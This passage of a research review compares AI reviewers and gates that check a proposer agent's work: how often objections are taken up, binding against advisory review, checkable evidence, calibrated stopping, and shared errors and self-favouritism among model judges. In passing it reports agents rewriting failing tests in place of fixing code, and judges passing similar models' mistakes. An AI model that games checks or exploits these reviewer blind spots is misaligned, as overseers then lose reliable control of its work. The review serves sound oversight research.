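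Two changes meant to improve the pipeline's uptake of objections had mixed effects on accuracy. Requiring the proposer to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's objection lowered accuracy to 82.5%, and correct objections changed the next answer only 17.5% of the time. The proposer could acknowledge the objection and carry on as before. Putting the objection directly into the proposer's working context raised accuracy to 86.3%, but correct objections changed the next answer 22.7% of the time, less often than in the original pipeline. Better uptake therefore can't be the whole reason for the gain in accuracy.

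A smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 27B also complicates the explanation. On 835 problems, the pipeline scored 65.6% and the discussion 58.7%, even though correct objections changed the answer far more often in the discussion (74.2% against 9.2%). These experiments are good evidence that a precise reviewer can have little effect on the result. They are much weaker evidence that a system becomes more accurate when correct objections change its answers more often, and they don't settle whether discussion is generally better than a single reviewer.

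### Revisions that are still wrong

Even when a proposer changes its answer, the new answer is often wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, with models ranging from a very small Llama model to GPT-4.1. Some combinations had several copies of a model debate an answer, while others had one model review its own. Depending on the combination, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

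"Detection" in this study means only that the answer changed. No separate reviewer issued rejections, and a model may have changed its answer for reasons other than noticing an error. The tests also used older models, mostly without extended reasoning. Still, Tanveer's counts give similar figures on the same measure, with 74% of changed answers wrong after self-review and 50% wrong after review by a model from the other family.

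Review can be useful even when most revisions fail. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, but accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Part of that gain may come from taking a majority vote. The rest is possible because replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy. Contrary to what Nilayam and colleagues argue, extra rounds can therefore improve expected accuracy while most revisions fail, as long as more answers are corrected than spoiled.

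Their account of damage is hard to reconcile with their results. They report that fewer than 2% of changes altered an answer that had been right. But when GPT-4.1 reviewed its own answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it changed about 22% of them, and about a third of the new answers were right. If nearly all of the changed answers had been wrong before, accuracy should have risen by about 7 points, but it fell by 2. About 9% of all the answers must therefore have gone from right to wrong or become unreadable, so damage probably explains much more of the result than they acknowledge.

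### Does better feedback produce better revisions?

A good critique does help. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, gave models up to ten rounds of feedback from another model that could see the correct answer but was not allowed to reveal it. On AIME problems, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with this feedback, 26.7 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But every model they tested levelled off below the accuracy it could have reached by using all the feedback it received. When the strongest model, Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, kept getting a problem wrong, it had usually received sound feedback and failed to act on it.

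Newer models can improve a lot with feedback, but some improve more than others. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang et al., 2026) tested 16 models on tasks where each failed attempt brought feedback. On one set of difficult reasoning tasks, no model solved more than about 14% in five independent attempts, while Claude Opus 4.7 solved 50% in five attempts with feedback. On a coding benchmark, the gap between the best and worst models was 10.8 points with independent attempts and 51.7 points with feedback. A proposer's score without feedback therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will respond to a reviewer.

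Some models in these tests resubmitted the same work unchanged. Others fixed everything the feedback mentioned but broke requirements that the earlier version had met. A reviewer that checks only whether the proposer addressed its comments will miss this second failure. The tests were also easier than a real gate because models received feedback only after a genuine failure, so they never faced a false rejection. Yen and colleagues found that critics with access to the grading criteria generally helped models repair far more of the failed requirements, but a reviewer at a gate may not have such criteria.

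*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) reports that replacing a small critic with a larger one did not reliably improve the revised work, because a critique's usefulness depends on whether the proposer can carry it out. It therefore makes sense to test a reviewer and proposer together.

In practical computer work, too, agents often find an error without fixing it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten agents that work through a command line and can test their own solutions by running programs. The researchers rebuilt each agent's first complete solution and ran the official tests on it, so they knew whether it was right when the agent checked it. The agents detected 61% of their wrong solutions and repaired 49% of the ones they detected. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 93%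 of the time, but when a check found no error, it was right only 52% of the time.

Work after the first complete solution still raised accuracy by an average of 25 points. These agents were checking their own work, and language models classified the outcome of each check, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain. But the gain is much larger than Tanveer found for self-review. A plausible reason is that these agents ran programs, and a failed command gives an agent something concrete to fix.

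### If the gate only withholds work

If a gate simply blocks what the reviewer rejects, it no longer matters how well the proposer can fix its work. The gate's usefulness depends on how many wrong answers it stops and how many right ones it withholds. Tanveer did not test this design, but the pilot's counts show what each reviewer would have released.

| Reviewer | Answers released | Right among those released | Right answers withheld |
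|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52 (52%) | 0 |
| Same model | 41 | 34 (83%) | 18 |
| Other family | 72 | 51 (71%) | 1 |
| Weak model | 98 | 52 (53%) | 0 |

Self-review now looks considerably better. The work it passes is the most reliable of the three, although it withholds more than a third of the right answers. Of the other family's 28 rejections, 27 were of wrong answers, compared with 41 of 59 for self-review, but the other family lets through three times as many errors.

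For a gate that only withholds work, the choice of reviewer depends on how much harm a wrong release does, although Tanveer suggests that precision should matter more than the detection rate. Compared with the other family's reviewer, self-review stops 14 more wrong answers and withholds 17 more right ones. It is therefore the better gate if the harm from releasing a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 times the benefit of releasing a right one. If the harm is more than about 4.9 times the benefit, the team would do better to release nothing. These break-even points come from 100 problems and would change with the base rate, but the same calculation works for any gate if we know how many right and wrong answers it releases and withholds.

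Revision produces more right answers but can make the output less reliable. In the pilot, nobody reviewed the revised answers before they counted as final. Of the 28 answers the other family rejected, only 13 were right after revision. Adding all 28 to the 72 accepted answers raises the number of right answers from 51 to 64 but lowers their share from 71% to 64%. To get the repairs without the extra errors, a team has to send each revision through the gate again.

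## Should a reviewer advise, block or replace?

How much power a reviewer should have is a separate question from how good it is. Two teams can run the same reviewer on the same code changes and receive the same comments, but ship different software because only one team lets the proposer merge despite an objection.

### Reasons to make a verdict binding

A proposer can ignore a reviewer that only advises. In the pipeline that Yang, Jiang and colleagues tested, a correct objection changed the next answer only about a third of the time. *Opera* (2026) describes an almost purely advisory critic, which sits between a coding agent and its underlying model and adds notes when the agent seems stuck or tries to finish. If the critic times out or sends an unreadable reply, the agent's request goes through unchanged, so the critic can never block the agent. This protects the team from a broken critic,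 but not from an agent that ignores correct advice. The critic does more than advise only at the end of a task, when its note replaces the agent's attempt to finish.

A reviewer's binding power matters more when an action is hard to undo, since a comment on a payment is of little use once the money has gone. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes agents that run computer simulations of atoms. Most face review when they try to finish a subtask, but the agent that runs the simulation program LAMMPS must pass review by two critics before it can submit a job.

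A proposer's instructions and training also push it towards finishing the task, and an objection stands in the way. Tiwari, Vass and Singh (2026), in *Assay*, cite earlier research on models that rewrote a failing test instead of fixing the code. They favour building rules such as "no agent approves its own work" into the software that runs the agents, because a model under pressure may not follow a written instruction. *AION* (2026), which describes a group of agents for analysing time series, bars lower-level agents from dismissing a reviewer's objection, so that the system can "resist its own momentum". These are arguments about design, and Tiwari and colleagues did not measure whether agents do better work under their rules.

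### Reasons to keep it advisory

When a reviewer can block, its false rejections discard correct work. In Tanveer's pilot, withholding every answer the same-model reviewer rejected would have lost 18 correct answers, whereas revision made only three correct answers wrong.

A binding verdict also needs a rule for deadlock, because a proposer and reviewer can disagree indefinitely. The atomistic-simulation system allows its critics two rounds and then marks the subtask as failed. Assay automatically sends a claim to a person after three objections, and only a person can then settle it. Either rule ends the loop, but Assay's can leave a backlog of claims for people to review. If a team had sent every same-model rejection in Tanveer's pilot to one person, that person would have had to read 59 of the 100 answers.

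A gate may also make people check less carefully. Suppose a colleague who reads every change catches 70% of the wrong ones, so 30% get through. The team then adds a gate that stops half of the wrong changes. If the colleague still catches 70% of the rest, only 15% get through. But if the colleague starts to skim and catches only 30%, then 35% get through, which is worse than having no gate. In this example, the gate helps only if the colleague catches more than 40% of the wrong changes that reach them. Tiwari and colleagues list what their own gate does not guarantee because "a mechanical floor invites over-reading".

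### Who checks the reviewer?

The remaining objection is that a fallible reviewer must itself be checked, which Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, calls a measurement regress. To know how accurate a reviewer is, a team needs to know which work was actually correct. Tests can supply part of the answer, but they miss bugs, and writing better tests is the problem the team hoped the reviewer would solve. A stronger reviewer would also need its accuracy measured.

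A small pilot by Kadaboina shows the difficulty. It used 100 short programming problems from two public collections, HumanEval and MBPP, with a reference solution and a deliberately broken version of each. A panel of three Anthropic models, deciding by majority, caught nearly all the broken versions, but it also flagged 5% of the HumanEval reference solutions and 42% of the MBPP ones as faulty. Some of the MBPP solutions did contain bugs that the tests had missed, so the tests couldn't show how many of these alarms were false. One person judged the disputed cases. The rates are also rough because some of the same problems were used to select the prompt.

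The regress objection is weaker than it first appears, because a team needs only a good enough estimate of its reviewer's error rates, not certainty. It can get that estimate by having experts label a sample of the work. This is expensive, and the team has to repeat it when the proposer changes, but it doesn't require an endless chain of judges. The objection is more serious where experts disagree, as they may over a diagnosis or a loan.

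A more direct reply is that the chain can stop at evidence that a machine or a person can check. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to work from the 1990s on proof-carrying code, in which a supplier sends a program with a proof that the receiving computer can check. The receiver doesn't have to trust the supplier or be as clever.

Kadaboina proposes a standard record for such evidence. An insurance agent might claim that an applicant's debt-to-income ratio is below 0.40 and that a written policy offers a certain price to such applicants. A program can fetch the applicant's record and compare the number, then fetch the policy and look for the quoted words. These checks establish that the agent reported its sources correctly, but not that the record is accurate, that the policy is fair or that the agent made a good decision.

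### How far checkable evidence goes

Guo and colleagues tested the idea on code. They collected 154 attempts by GPT-5.4 to fix reported bugs, of which 101 were defective, usually because the change left something out. In one case, the agent had to make Django, a web framework, reject any value other than true or false. Its patch looked right, but it still accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to true.

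The reviewers were older or smaller models. On a set of 32 patches, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects when it saw only the patch. When it also saw an organized but unchecked summary of the requirements and possible omissions, it caught 91% but rejected 86% of the acceptable patches. The summary made GPT-4.1 more likely to reject patches in general, without making it much better at telling good ones from bad.

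The researchers then added the official test results. On the other 122 patches, five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches than with the unchecked summary. Two made no mistakes. But the same tests had determined which patches counted as correct, so the reviewers essentially only had to read the result. This shows that a weak reviewer can use decisive evidence, but a team with decisive tests hardly needs a reviewer.

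Without the official tests, the results were poor. The researchers had a model write new tests and kept a test only if it failed on the original code, which shows that it detects something the patch was meant to change. They also looked for errors that a program could find without running the code. The resulting system rejected 76% of bad patches and 66% of good ones, so a bad patch was only about 1.15 times as likely to be rejected. Most of the false rejections came from cases that the automatic checks had left undecided and passed to the reviewer.

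Checkable evidence can also mislead. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) considers false claims that a reviewer's concern has been fixed. This happens when nobody ran a check, the check was too narrow, or it passed on an older version of the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) adds that generated tests can repeat the mistake in the code they test.

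Assay mainly addresses missing and outdated checks. Its merge gate is an ordinary program that doesn't use a model. It ties each claim, such as "the tests pass", to a digital fingerprint of the relevant code and its dependencies. If any of that code changes, the claim expires. The gate also blocks a merge if the number of tests has fallen since earlier evidence, unless a person has approved the change. In a scripted trial, it blocked all nine cheating methods its developers had written. However, a reviewer still has to accept each claim, and that reviewer can be a model that accepts a weak set of tests.

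### The same review under two rules

Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, isolates the effect of a reviewer's power by applying two rules to exactly the same reviews. Each task offers seven options and sets two duties in order. The proposer must first satisfy a constraint, and then choose the best of the options that satisfy it. A proposal can therefore be in one of three states:

- Correct. It satisfies the constraint and is the best such option.
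- Violating. It breaks the constraint.
- Compliant but not best. It satisfies the constraint, but a better option exists.

The reviewer sees the task and the proposal, fills in a form with the relevant figures, says whether the proposal breaks the constraint, and recommends an option, which may be the one already proposed. Under broad override, that recommendation becomes the final decision as long as a program can read the form. Under an evidence gate, the recommendation replaces the proposal only if the form correctly shows that the proposal breaks the constraint and that the replacement satisfies it. A program checks the figures against the task.

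Part of the result follows from the rules. An evidence gate can't spoil a correct proposal or improve a compliant one, because no valid proof of a violation exists in either case. The experiment measures how often broad override spoils correct proposals and how often it improves compliant ones.

Ali used two sets of 96 tasks. In the spatial tasks, seven imaginary parties each have a preferred policy, and the best option is the closest to all of them overall that isn't too far from one protected party. In the portfolio tasks, the reviewer compares combinations of public projects that must stay within a budget and serve enough of a protected group, and the best option has the greatest public benefit. Two open models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, reviewed every task three times, once with a proposal in each state.

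The table shows what broad override did to compliant proposals. The evidence gate left all of them unchanged.

| Tasks | Reviewer | Correct proposals spoiled, of 96 | Other compliant proposals made best, of 96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Qwen | 85 | 2 |
| Spatial | Mistral | 85 | 6 |
| Portfolio | Qwen | 57 | 49 |
| Portfolio | Mistral | 39 | 84 |

On the spatial tasks, reviewers with broad override left only 11 of the 96 correct proposals in place, but they also had almost no ability to do the task. Choosing at random among the seven options would have left about 14. When Ali had the same models make their own proposals, they usually picked the option that was best for the protected party instead of the best one overall. They had probably made the same mistake when reviewing.

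The portfolio tasks are more informative because the reviewers were competent at them. Mistral found the best option for 84 of the 96 compliant proposals that could be improved. The evidence gate prevented all 84 improvements, a loss of 87.5 percentage points. But Mistral also spoiled 39 proposals that were already correct.

When a proposal violated a constraint, the gate led to the best option as often as broad override did, except with Qwen on the portfolio tasks, where it did so 2.1 points less often. The gate also stopped reviewers from replacing a compliant option with one that broke the constraint. Across all three states of the portfolio tasks, it raised the share of final choices that satisfied the constraints by 28.5 points for Qwen and 4.2 for Mistral.

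### When does the evidence gate win?

Which rule gives more correct final decisions depends on how many proposals were correct to begin with. Take only the compliant proposals, and let *c* be the share of them that are already best. Let *S* be the rate at which broad override spoils correct proposals and *I* the rate at which it turns the others into the best option. The evidence gate saves *cS* and gives up (1 − *c*)*I*, so it wins when

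*c* > *I* / (*S* + *I*).

For Qwen on the spatial tasks, *S* is 88.5% and *I* is 2.1%, so the evidence gate outperforms broad override when more than 2.1/(88.5 + 2.1), or 2.3%, of compliant proposals are correct. On the portfolio tasks, the threshold is 51.0/(59.4 + 51.0), or 46.2%. For Mistral, the thresholds are 6.6% on the spatial tasks and 68.3% on the portfolio tasks. A team could therefore use the same reviewer with the evidence gate for one kind of work and broad override for another.

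The models' own proposals on the spatial tasks fit this calculation. Of Qwen's 82 compliant proposals, 8 were correct (9.8%), which is above its threshold, and the evidence gate did better than broad override by 6.3 points. Of Mistral's 93, only 4 were correct (4.3%), which is below its threshold, and broad override did better by 2.1 points, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

The break-even calculation weights a spoiled decision and a missed improvement equally, and it leaves out changes that make a proposal better without making it the best. A team that cares much more about avoiding violations than about finding the best option might prefer the evidence gate even below the threshold.

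These results come from two small, compressed open models on synthetic tasks with seven options and a known best answer. When Ali tested the models' own proposals, the same model was both proposer and reviewer. The percentages are unlikely to carry over to larger models or to open-ended work such as writing code, but the method should, because any team that can label a sample of proposals can measure *c*, *S* and *I* for its own reviewer.

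### Letting the reviewer choose

Perhaps the reviewers spoiled so many proposals because they were always asked to recommend something. Ali tested this on 48 of the spatial tasks by adding options to the form to retain the proposal, replace it, or escalate if the reviewer couldn't verify the comparison. The decision changed only if the reviewer explicitly chose "replace".

The menu stopped Qwen from spoiling correct proposals. It kept all 48 of them, but it also kept all 48 that met the constraint but were not the best option, and 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral, by contrast, replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse options, three of which broke the constraint. Of the 48 compliant proposals that could be improved, it found the best option for 30 but introduced violations in five others.

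Neither model escalated once in 288 reviews, so a reviewer that is allowed to pass on a hard case may not do so. Assay's reviewers can also choose to escalate, but its automatic rule works even if they never do.

When Ali applied the evidence gate, a rule outside the model, to Mistral's answers from the menu, it protected all 48 correct proposals and prevented the five new violations, which Mistral's own discretion had failed to do. But it also lost the 30 improvements. Ali suggests combining the two powers, so that a reviewer could overrule a proposal on its own authority when it can prove a violation, and would send a proposed improvement to a vote, a person or a more expensive process. Ali didn't test this combination, but it seems a sensible default because it gives the reviewer binding power where a program can confirm that it is right, and keeps its other ideas for consideration.

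### Turning scores into a stop decision

Much work has no constraint that a program can check, but a team can still limit a reviewer's authority by letting it act only when its score passes a threshold tested on past work. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) does this for a reviewer that scores an agent's run after each step, so the system can stop a failing run early.

Sadhuka and colleagues show that stopping every run the reviewer gives less than, say, a 1% chance of success can lose many runs that would have succeeded. This can happen even if the scores are calibrated, meaning that runs scored at 1% succeed 1% of the time. Suppose that out of 100,000 runs, 99,000 score 0.5% and 1,000 score 50%. Then 495 of the low-scoring runs would succeed, as would 500 of the others. Stopping every low-scoring run loses 495 of the 995 successful ones, or about half, even though each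 decision to stop had only a 0.5% chance of being wrong.

E-valuator sets the threshold differently. The team first collects past runs, with the reviewer's scores and a label for whether each run succeeded, and splits them into two groups. It uses the first group to train a simple statistical model that estimates, after each step, the ratio

*M* = (probability of these scores if the run will fail) / (probability of these scores if the run will succeed).

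A high *M* means that the scores so far look much more like those of a failing run. The team then finds the highest *M* that each successful run in the second group reached, and sets the threshold near the top of these values so that few successful runs would have crossed it. In use, the system stops a run as soon as *M* crosses the threshold.

For the guarantee, the team chooses the largest share of successful runs it is willing to stop, *α*, and the chance it will accept that the calibrated procedure stops more than this share, *δ*. The second group must contain enough successful runs, *n*, for (1 − *α*)ⁿ to be no larger than *δ*. With both set at 5%, the minimum is 59 successful runs. Lowering *α* to 1% raises it to 299. With too few successful runs, the procedure meets the guarantee only by never stopping anything, which makes it useless.

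In one test, an agent answered questions that required several searches, and Claude Haiku 3.5 scored its progress. With *α* at 40%, E-valuator stopped 78% of failing runs and 31% of successful ones. Using the raw scores with the same nominal limit stopped 84% of failing runs but 60% of successful ones. E-valuator stayed within the 40% limit on stopping successful runs, but the reviewer was still weak. Knowing that a run had been allowed to finish raised the odds that it was correct by a factor of only 0.69/0.22, or about 3.

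The guarantee bounds the rate of false rejections, but a team mainly worried about letting bad work through needs a bound on false acceptances. Sadhuka and colleagues note that swapping the roles of success and failure provides that bound instead. Either way, the other error rate has no guarantee, and a weak reviewer can make it high.

The guarantee also assumes that the past runs have correct labels and that new runs come from the same distribution. The second assumption fails if the proposer is new, the tasks are harder, or the proposer keeps revising its work until the score improves. Kadaboina's objection applies here too, because someone has to supply the labels.

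### Escalating when unsure

A related method lets the reviewer decide only when it is confident and passes everything else on. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) describes a version for models that compare two answers, in which a judge that isn't confident enough hands the case to another judge. It provides a guarantee on how often the confident verdicts agree with most human judges.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, apply a similar guarantee to factual questions. If the reviewer is unsure whether an answer is right, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still unsure, the system marks the question for a person, although the study had no people to take these cases. The error rate stayed within the chosen limit in every test, but the reviewer could decide few questions when the limit was strict. When Qwen3-14B judged a larger model's answers to hard questions,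 it could decide 53% of them with a 20% error limit and only 7% with a 10% limit.

This limit applies to approvals and rejections together, so it doesn't directly cap the share of approved work that is wrong. If a reviewer correctly rejects 90 answers and approves 10, five of them wrongly, its overall error rate is 5%, but half of the work it approved is wrong. A team that wants to trust approvals has to set the limit on approvals alone.

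A reviewer's confidence must also help predict whether its verdict is correct. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), which sends uncertain cases to a stronger model, reports that every model it tested as a judge was confident but close to guessing on prose with no reference answer. An untested confidence threshold would let most of those verdicts stand. Calibrating on labelled examples would expose the problem, but nearly all such work would then have to go to a person.

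## Do reviewers share the proposer's mistakes?

A reviewer that misses exactly the errors its proposer makes will approve all of them, even if it catches many errors made by other proposers. Software engineers ran into this problem decades before language models, when they tried to make software safer by writing several versions of the same program.

### Independently written programs

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from one specification without consulting each other. The system runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority answer, so a bug in one version does no harm if most of the others get that input right. The expected gain depends on the assumption that the versions fail independently. Under that assumption, two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 should fail together on only one in a million.

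Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. Each program first had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

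Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities also shared faults, so local teaching doesn't explain them.

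A second program was still worth having. According to the published counts, when one program failed, another picked at random was right on the same input about 98% of the time. It failed about 1.8% of the time, compared with the 0.05% expected if failures were independent. Knight and Leveson concluded that several versions together may be less reliable than the theory predicts, but they did not conclude that the method never works.

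About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but causes errors at the task's limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle at one of them, and forgot that points on a line can give an angle of either 0 or 180 degrees. Programs with the same mistake did not always fail together. The cosine error caused between 71 and 206 failures in each affected program, but it made two of them fail together only eight times.

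Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that compilers and tests first remove the mistakes peculiar to each programmer, so the mistakes that remain are more often the ones programmers share. If that is right, a reviewer's record on untested work will overstate how well it catches the errors that get past a good test suite.

The experiment covered one task, with programs of at most 1,004 lines. Supporters of N-version programming attacked it, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused some critics of misdescribing it. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* also called the independence assumption problematic, adding that no experiment could justify it at the tiny failure rates that life-critical software requires. The question is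 current again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes.

### What two agents can have in common

The students had a specification and some training in common. Two agents can have much more.

Copies of one model have the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine the model's behaviour. If the proposer never learned a fact, a reviewer that is a copy of it didn't either. Models from different companies have different weights, but their training data may overlap, so both can learn a misconception that is common in public text.

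A reviewer that reads the proposer's conversation may adopt an assumption the proposer made early on. Both agents also usually work from the same instructions, so if a bug report leaves out a requirement, the proposer may write a change that doesn't meet it and the reviewer may find that the change matches the report.

These causes need different remedies. Starting the reviewer in a new conversation only keeps out the proposer's assumptions, and a different model will still read the same faulty bug report. To find what the report left out, the reviewer needs information from outside it.

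### Do different models make different mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used the published answers of more than 350 models to multiple-choice questions on two leaderboards, Stanford's HELM and one from Hugging Face.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | If models picked wrong options at random |
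|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more on their errors. On HELM, the study's regression implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a common developer adds 6.6 points and a common architecture 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy adds about 5. A reviewer from another company is therefore likely to make somewhat different mistakes, but how different is hard to predict from the company alone. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced a connection between the models.

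Some of this agreement may come from the questions. One wrong option is often more plausible than the others, so even unrelated models would choose it more often than chance. Errors in the answer key would also add to the agreement, because models that gave the same correct answer would be marked wrong together. This would affect the best models most, since they make the fewest real mistakes. The 60% figure doesn't necessarily apply to code or proofs, where there are many more ways to be wrong.

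The figures do show how common errors get through a gate when the reviewer solves the problem itself and accepts only answers that match its own. Zhou and colleagues found that models often check work in roughly this way. The false-accept rate is then

(how often the reviewer is wrong when the proposer is wrong) × (how often their wrong answers match).

Suppose the reviewer also fails on half of the questions the proposer gets wrong. The false-accept rate is 30% if their wrong answers match 60% of the time, and 17% if they match 33% of the time. Kim and colleagues saw this effect when they used one model's answers to grade the others. Each grader overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underestimated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were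 wrong.

A hiring simulation in the same study shows that correlated rejections matter too. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% reflects correct agreement among the models as well as shared error.

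### Measuring similarity with CAPA

Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right. A useful measure of similarity has to subtract that agreement, and it should not count two different wrong answers as a match. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed one that does both, called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA):

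CAPA = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*).

*A* is the agreement between the two models. Each model assigns a probability to each option, and *A* is the chance that the two models would pick the same option if each drew at random from its own probabilities, averaged over all the questions.

*E* is the agreement expected from two independent models that are as accurate as these two. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option, and every question has *k* options, then

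*E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)/(*k* − 1).

The first term is the chance that both models are right. The second is the chance that both are wrong and choose the same wrong option, assuming each wrong option is equally likely. A CAPA of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and a CAPA of 1 means they agree completely. Negative values mean they disagree more often than expected by chance.

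Suppose two models each get 70% of four-option questions right and always put all their probability on one option. If their answers were independent, they would both be right on 49% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 3%, so *E* is 52%. If they are actually both right on 60% and give the same wrong answer on 15%, *A* is 75% and CAPA is (0.75 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or about 0.48.

Goel and colleagues had nine models grade 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without a reference answer. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. This was partly because the more similar models were also more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge, and was generally higher for small judges.

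One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51%, against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B). If the written answers were about as accurate, the judge accepted at least half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least about a third of Llama's.

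Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that CAPA rises with accuracy, even between models from different developers. This fits Kim and colleagues' result, but the two studies used some of the same leaderboard data, so they aren't fully independent. Both used models from 2025 or earlier. If the trend has continued, teams with the strongest proposers will have the most trouble finding a reviewer that makes different mistakes.

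### Shared ignorance or favouritism?

A reviewer may pass a similar model's wrong answer because it has learned the same error, or because it is lenient towards text that resembles its own, even when it could otherwise detect the error. Goel and colleagues call their result "affinity bias", which suggests leniency, but their data fit shared errors at least as well. Removing the author's name or rewriting the text might prevent favouritism, but would do nothing about shared errors, because a reviewer that has learned a false statement as true will mark it correct no matter who wrote it.

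The best-known evidence of favouritism is from Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write summaries of news articles and then choose between pairs of summaries. When two models judged the same pairs, each made up of one summary from each model, their preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%, the total expected if both had applied the same standard of quality.

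The models might have preferred their own summaries only because of their style. A model that tends to write short summaries may also rate short summaries higher, whoever wrote them. Panickssery and colleagues therefore tested whether recognition plays a part. Without special training, GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from others 73.5% of the time. When they trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own work better or worse, the models preferred their own work more when they recognized it better and less when they recognized it worse.

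Panickssery and colleagues also labelled each summary with its source and then swapped the labels. On one of two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring the summary falsely labelled as their own, which looks like real favouritism. The swap had no clear effect on the other set or on Llama 2, and the researchers don't claim to have proved that recognition causes self-preference. Hiding the author from a reviewer is an easy precaution, though the style of the work may still reveal who wrote it.

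Later research tries harder to separate bias from merit. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a model's scores for its own answers with scores from other, trusted judges, and finds that writing style and training data both influence self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists* (2026) divides the bias into two parts. Suppose a model compares its own answer with another model's. Let *q* be the share of cases in which its own answer really is better, *m* the rate at which it picks its own answer in those cases, and *u* the rate at which it picks its own answer when that answer is worse. Then

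bias = (1 − *q*)*u* − *q*(1 − *m*).

The first part covers cases where the model prefers its own answer even though it is worse, and the second covers cases where it rejects its own answer even though it is better. The two can cancel out. With *q* at 80%, *m* at 90% and *u* at 40%, the overall bias is zero, although the model prefers its own answer in 40% of the cases where that answer is worse. For a gate, *u* matters most because it is closest to a false-accept rate.

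Even *u* doesn't isolate favouritism, since a model that judges its wrong answer correct will choose it whether or not it favours its own work. A fairer test would show the reviewer equally wrong answers from an unrelated model and check whether it accepts those just as often.

Model judges still seem to prefer related models in some of these stricter comparisons. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels of model judges, cites research that found this same-family bias after adjusting for answer quality, and a 2026 study by Pombal, Rei and Martins that found it when judges worked from a rubric of specific criteria. Other research it cites links self-preference to how predictable a text is to the judge. A model may therefore favour familiar wording without recognizing it as its own, in which case a sister model could have the same preference.

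### Errors that a model catches only in someone else's text

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same wrong statement (in the simplest cases, that one plus one is three) either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. Models usually corrected the error when it came from the user, but when it was in their own reply, they often stopped there or continued from it. Separating the proposer and reviewer agents can fix this failure.

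Tsui measures the difference as

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when it is in the user's message).

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time in one condition and 28% in the other has a gap of 65%. The average gap across 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5%. Tsui calls this a "self-correction blind spot", but the model can catch these errors when they appear somewhere else.

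The likely cause is training data. Ordinary collections of example conversations contain almost no replies that begin with a mistake and then correct it, whereas data for reasoning models contain many. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from reasoning data reduced its gap by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average gap by 89%. Reasoning models had little or no gap, so the gap in current systems is probably much smaller than the headline number.

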